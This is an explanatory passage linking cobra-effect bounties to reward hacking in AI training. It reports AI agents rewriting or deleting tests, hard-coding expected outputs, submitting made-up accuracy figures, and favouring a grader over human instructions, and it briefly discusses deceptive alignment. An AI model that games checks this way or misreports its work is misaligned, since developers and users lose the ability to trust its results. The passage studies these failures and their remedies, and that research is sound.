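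Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest that some hunters also preferred large males as trophies. This would be a non-causal effect, because the hunters chose among existing pigs. The bounty was the same for a male's tail as for a female's, but one male can mate with many females, so shooting males hardly slows the herd's growth. Adult males made up 45% of the pigs killed in the south area, and the number of males per female in the photographs fell from 2.19 to 0.81. But 43 of the 78 pigs killed there were female, so the preference was at most partial. Hunters probably liked trophies before anyone paid them, which makes that taste part of their original goal, G_A0.

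To help the hunters, the base gave them free corn and canteen waste as bait, and they spread 70 tons of it. Holtfreter described hunters who shot three or four pigs from a group of 15 or 20 and left the rest well fed and wary of the sound of tyres. It is more natural to call this an unintended side effect than a loophole the hunters discovered, because the base itself handed out the food. One could still call it a causal Goodhart effect, since the bait increased both the number of tails and the number of pigs.

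The size of the bait's effect is uncertain. Pig density more than doubled in the south, where hunters could use bait, while the change in the north was small enough to be chance. Yet the number of young per female rose almost as much in the north as in the south. A severe drought was ending and the oaks had produced an unusually large crop of acorns, which probably explains many of the births. The south also had more hardwood forest, so it may have had more acorns as well as more bait. Ditchkoff and colleagues offer both the bait and the trophy hunting as hypotheses.

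### What each kind of record can establish

Archives mostly preserve the metric, because governments keep accounts of what they pay for. The Madras figures give an exact count of the snakes paid for but don't show how many remained. Archives can prove that a practice existed if somebody recorded an instance, as with the rat farm outside Hanoi, but they can seldom show how common it was. When people had reason to hide a practice, the lack of a record is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

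An analyst can use plant data to detect Y because operators measure product and waste separately. The analyst can see which rose, by how much and whether the rules had just changed. The weakness of the data is that the people who earn the credits also supply the measurements.

A field study can measure the goal itself. At Fort Benning, scientists used cameras to count living pigs independently of the tails hunters handed in, so they could tell that the bounty was failing. They could not determine the cause, because the two areas differed in habitat as well as hunting rules, and the bounty applied across the whole base. A convincing measurement of a cobra effect would need figures for the metric, Y and the goal from a single scheme, ideally before and after a change in the reward. The data from the Russian plants come closest, though the plants' emissions without the credits can only be estimated.

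## What the cobra effect implies for AI objectives

Manheim and Garrabrant's model applies to AI training with few changes. The developer is the regulator, the system in training is the agent, and the reward, a number that scores the system's behaviour, is the metric. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, a program or a person scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. This adjustment corresponds to the bounty. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend.

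The cobra effect model fits AI training least well at the equation G_AR = G_A0 + M_R, which adds the metric to the agent's own goal. A cobra hunter knows about the bounty and decides whether to pursue it, but a system in training may not represent its reward. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter of an AI textbook, describes the performance measure as applied by outside observers, and an agent can do well by it without representing it. The chapter's example is a program that computes square roots. So training might give a system the goal of getting reward, or only habits that earned reward in the past.

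There is some evidence for the desire. Rogero reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm prefer, then tested it on cases where human instructions and the grader conflicted. o3 favoured the grader, more strongly at later stages of its training. A system with only habits would have little reason to change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so this result, though it covers only one model, suggests that training had added something like M_R to o3's goal.

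Training also differs from a bounty because its effects last after the reward stops. A hunter who is no longer paid goes back to his old goal, G_A0, but a trained system keeps behaving as the reward shaped it after its release, when it no longer receives reward.

### A cleaner that brings in dirt

The closest machine version of the cobra farm appears in a footnote in the same chapter. Russell and Norvig imagine a designer who measures a floor-vacuuming agent's success by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The goal G is a clean floor, M is the dirt collected, and Y is the dirt the agent carried in.

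Suppose the floor gathers 1 kilogram of dirt a day. An honest cleaner scores 1, while one that brings in and cleans up another 5 kilograms scores 6. Both floors are equally clean by evening, so the metric has failed even though the outcome is no worse, as in year two of the invented bounty. Russell and Norvig would rather measure how clean the floor is, though they admit this is harder than weighing dirt. They also mention a measure that includes electricity and noise. That would deter the cleaner from bringing in dirt only if hauling it used a lot of electricity, because cleaning up a kilogram takes the same electricity and makes the same noise wherever the dirt came from.

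The cleaner is a thought experiment, but something similar happened in a trained system. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour. One of them, Mikayel Samvelyan, helped to build a set of battles in the computer game StarCraft II for teams of learning agents. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Samvelyan recalls that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let their shields recover and then damaged them again.

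This resembles the Hanoi rat catchers, who took the tails and released the rats to breed, more than the cobra farm. The agents left alive the enemies whose shields would regrow, but did not make any shields themselves.

### Causal or adversarial?

If the dirt-dumping cleaner's only goal is a high score, it is unclear whether its behaviour is adversarial or causal Goodhart. In the forum post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar describe an adversarial agent as one that has a different goal and exploits the proxy to advance it. The cobra breeder fits this description because his goal is an income, but the cleaner does not because it has no goal beyond the proxy.

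*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* requires only that the agent's goals differ from the regulator's. The cleaner meets this requirement because its goal is to collect dirt, while the developer's is a clean floor. Since the developer gave the cleaner its goal, this is a normal cobra effect. The paper defines causal Goodhart in terms of the regulator's action, so someone who regards the cleaner as the developer's tool rather than a separate actor could call this plain causal Goodhart, although the causal diagram is the same under both classifications.

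Whether a better reward fixes the problem depends on the system's goal. It should improve the behaviour of a system that pursues only reward, but may only change how a system with another goal pursues that goal. Krakovna and Kumar classify deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well so that training won't change its own goal, as adversarial Goodhart. A system trained from scratch on a game probably has little or no goal of its own before training. Language models are a less clear case, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards them.

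Krakovna and Kumar also sort the ways of misspecifying an objective by Goodhart effect:

| Problem | Example | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen formalism cannot quite express what the designer wants | A reward that is only the best available approximation | Regressional |
| Specification gaming | A boat in a racing game circles to hit the same targets repeatedly | Extremal (change in regime) |
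| Side effects | An agent breaks a vase that its reward ignores | Extremal (model insufficiency) |
| Tampering | An agent paid to deliver diamonds alters its reward function to pay for rocks | Causal |

Krakovna and Kumar's diagram for tampering has two arrows into the proxy, one from the true objective and one from an unrelated variable. It matches Manheim and Garrabrant's diagram for the normal cobra effect, with the unrelated variable in the place of Y. But Krakovna and Kumar reserve tampering for agents that exploit flaws in the reward's implementation. The boat exploited no such flaw, because it followed the scoring rule as written. Dharna and colleagues note that it scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the course. The cleaner and the cobra breeder also collect their rewards under the announced rule, so by this reasoning they would be extremal cases, although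 they are causal according to the diagram.

Garrabrant's sampling test supports the diagram. Among cleaners that have never brought in dirt, the ones that collect the most also clean the most, so the failure disappears when the designer only selects. But a training algorithm selects from the system's own attempts, and as soon as one attempt includes dumping dirt, the algorithm reinforces it. Both descriptions seem right because the algorithm selects while the system intervenes. Krakovna and Kumar are unsure where adversarial effects belong in their scheme, since an adversary can exploit any kind of gap.

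### Rewarding progress without rewarding cycles

Both the boat and the StarCraft agents responded to rewards for intermediate progress. Designers add such rewards, a practice called reward shaping, because a learner that gets no reward until it finishes the whole task may never happen to finish it. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case of shaping gone wrong. The simulated rider had to keep its balance and reach a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the other half.

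In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. An agent that moves back and forth for long enough will earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

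The slides present a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state of the world a number Φ, called its potential, and pays an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ = 1 and the potential in the row of positions rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a forward step now earns 2 and a backward step loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2, the same as before the designer added any extra reward.

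For the bounty, let γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the number of live cobras. Breeding a cobra lowers Φ by 1, so the breeder pays 1, then earns it back by killing the cobra. A hunter who kills a wild cobra still earns 1. With γ below 1, breeding and killing a cobra earns the same as leaving the number of cobras unchanged for two steps.

The theorem states that if the extra reward has this form, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. As Klassen notes, shaping also lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s), so the remedy preserves near-optimal policies too, which is useful because real learners rarely find an optimal one. Ng and colleagues also proved that unless the designer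 can assume more about the environment, adding any other kind of reward may make a worse policy optimal.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential built into its estimates of how good each action is. The shaping therefore works more like initial guidance than a second goal.

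The remedy works only if the regulator can observe the state, including the bred snakes. If the breeder hides his cages, the official charges nothing for the birth and pays 1 for the carcass, just as under the original bounty. A simulator avoids this problem because it tracks every shield point, so the StarCraft designers could have penalized the agents for each one that grew back.

Shaping must also be added to a true reward. When γ = 1, the theorem requires the task to end in a state with a potential of zero. Suppose a district goes from 1,000 cobras to 600 before the scheme closes. It earns 400 for the reduction and another 600 on closing, when Φ moves from −600 to 0. A district that does nothing earns all 1,000 on closing. The totals are equal, so F alone gives no reason to kill cobras and can only help a learner find what some other reward already favours. If a government left out the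 final payment, it would be paying for the reduction itself, but that would no longer be shaping, and it would need the count of living cobras that it originally lacked.

Potential-based shaping does not improve an underlying reward that measures the goal poorly. A cleaner rewarded for each kilogram of dirt collected would still dump dirt to collect it again. The caps on HFC-23 credits were cruder than shaping, but they limited the damage from a bad metric.

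### Language models and software tests

Developers of language models often use software tests as the reward because running them takes little compute. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A developer takes a real bug and its fix from a public project, gives the model the code from before the fix, and rewards it if its version passes tests that the original code failed. The goal is a correct fix, and the metric is whether the tests pass. Known hacks, all of which are metric manipulation, include editing or deleting the tests, special-casing the inputs that the tests use, and ending the program early with a signal of success.

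*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed models as they learned such a hack. The models received a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The experimenters allowed the models to edit the function that ran the tests but never suggested doing so. From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but most of these failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. The models then turned to solving the problems honestly. When that also brought too little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests, with a different strategy. We would expect this sequence from the cobra model, in which the agent moves to whichever activity raises the metric most easily.

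In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often finished models take such routes when an honest one is available. He gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or building a data-processing pipeline, and recorded every command and file they used. A separate program, which the models could not access, recomputed the right answers. In one task, the model had to prepare data, train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the classifier. It then submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

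Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most useful comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which exploited the tasks only 0.6% of the time. It shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had little of its reinforcement learning, so comparing the two resembles comparing villages with and without a bounty. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in everything that followed their initial training. The numbers are also small. If every link in Thaman's chains of tasks counts separately, each model would have faced 180 tasks, and the percentages would match 25 exploits by R1-Zero and 1 by DeepSeek-V3.

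Closing off the shortcuts, for example by removing files that contained answers, cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing the models' success at the tasks. But some models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. That also fits the cobra model, since faking takes less effort relative to honest work as the honest work gets harder.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a later test, found much more cheating. Judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The experimenters had planted the shortcuts, so the figure is better evidence of how readily agents take a shortcut than of how often they meet one.

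Neither rate measures how far the metric drifts from the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance with two sets of tests for each of 30 large programming tasks. The agent could see and run the first set, which checked features one at a time. It never saw the second set, which checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The gap between the two pass rates serves the same purpose as the pig cameras at Fort Benning.

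All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In the worst case among the largest tasks, the gap reached 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent that was asked to write a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the expected output for each test input.

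Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. The lookup table is a clear case of metric manipulation. But a programmer who built each feature honestly and connected them badly would also pass the first set and fail the second. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if part of the gap were due to lack of skill.

### OpenAI's goblins

A non-causal cobra effect in a language model would need only selection by a flawed score, without any tampering. The best candidate is a verbal habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced to a training reward. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI had trained them to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing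 "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

The goal was a playful style and the metric was the reward score. The training algorithm favoured the sampled answers that scored highest, which happened to mention goblins more often. Developers then used some of the models' answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this kind of selection, in which the cases chosen in one generation produce the next.

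One could also call the effect causal, since a model that adds a goblin to an answer changes a cause of the answer's score. Whether to call it that again depends on what counts as a case. If each sampled answer is a case, training selected among answers that already existed, which seems the better description of how the habit began. Once the model had learned the habit, saying that it inserts goblins describes the effect about as well.

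The episode also shows that a reward's effects can continue after the reward is removed. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause and its training examples were full of goblins.

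### Paying a model to fix its own faults

None of these cases is a true cobra farm, in which an agent produces the thing it is rewarded for removing. For a coding agent, that would mean planting bugs in order to fix them. There seems to be no published experiment designed to test whether an AI agent will do this.

The nearest thing to a test for this effect is a check in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which trained language models to improve their answers after a challenge. The training rewarded models for correcting a flawed first answer, so a model could earn more reward by making its first answer worse. The researchers tested for this exploit because, they write, it "has been observed in this codebase". In the training runs they report, first answers did not become less accurate. They rightly treat this as weak evidence, because accuracy rose in every version of the training, including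 one that did not reward corrections.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could reward one group of coding agents for each bug they fix and another for the quality of the finished program, then compare how many bugs each group introduces. Version-control software records who changed every line, so the experimenter could observe Y, which an official counting dead snakes could not. Telling planted bugs from accidental ones would be harder, but comparing the groups would help.
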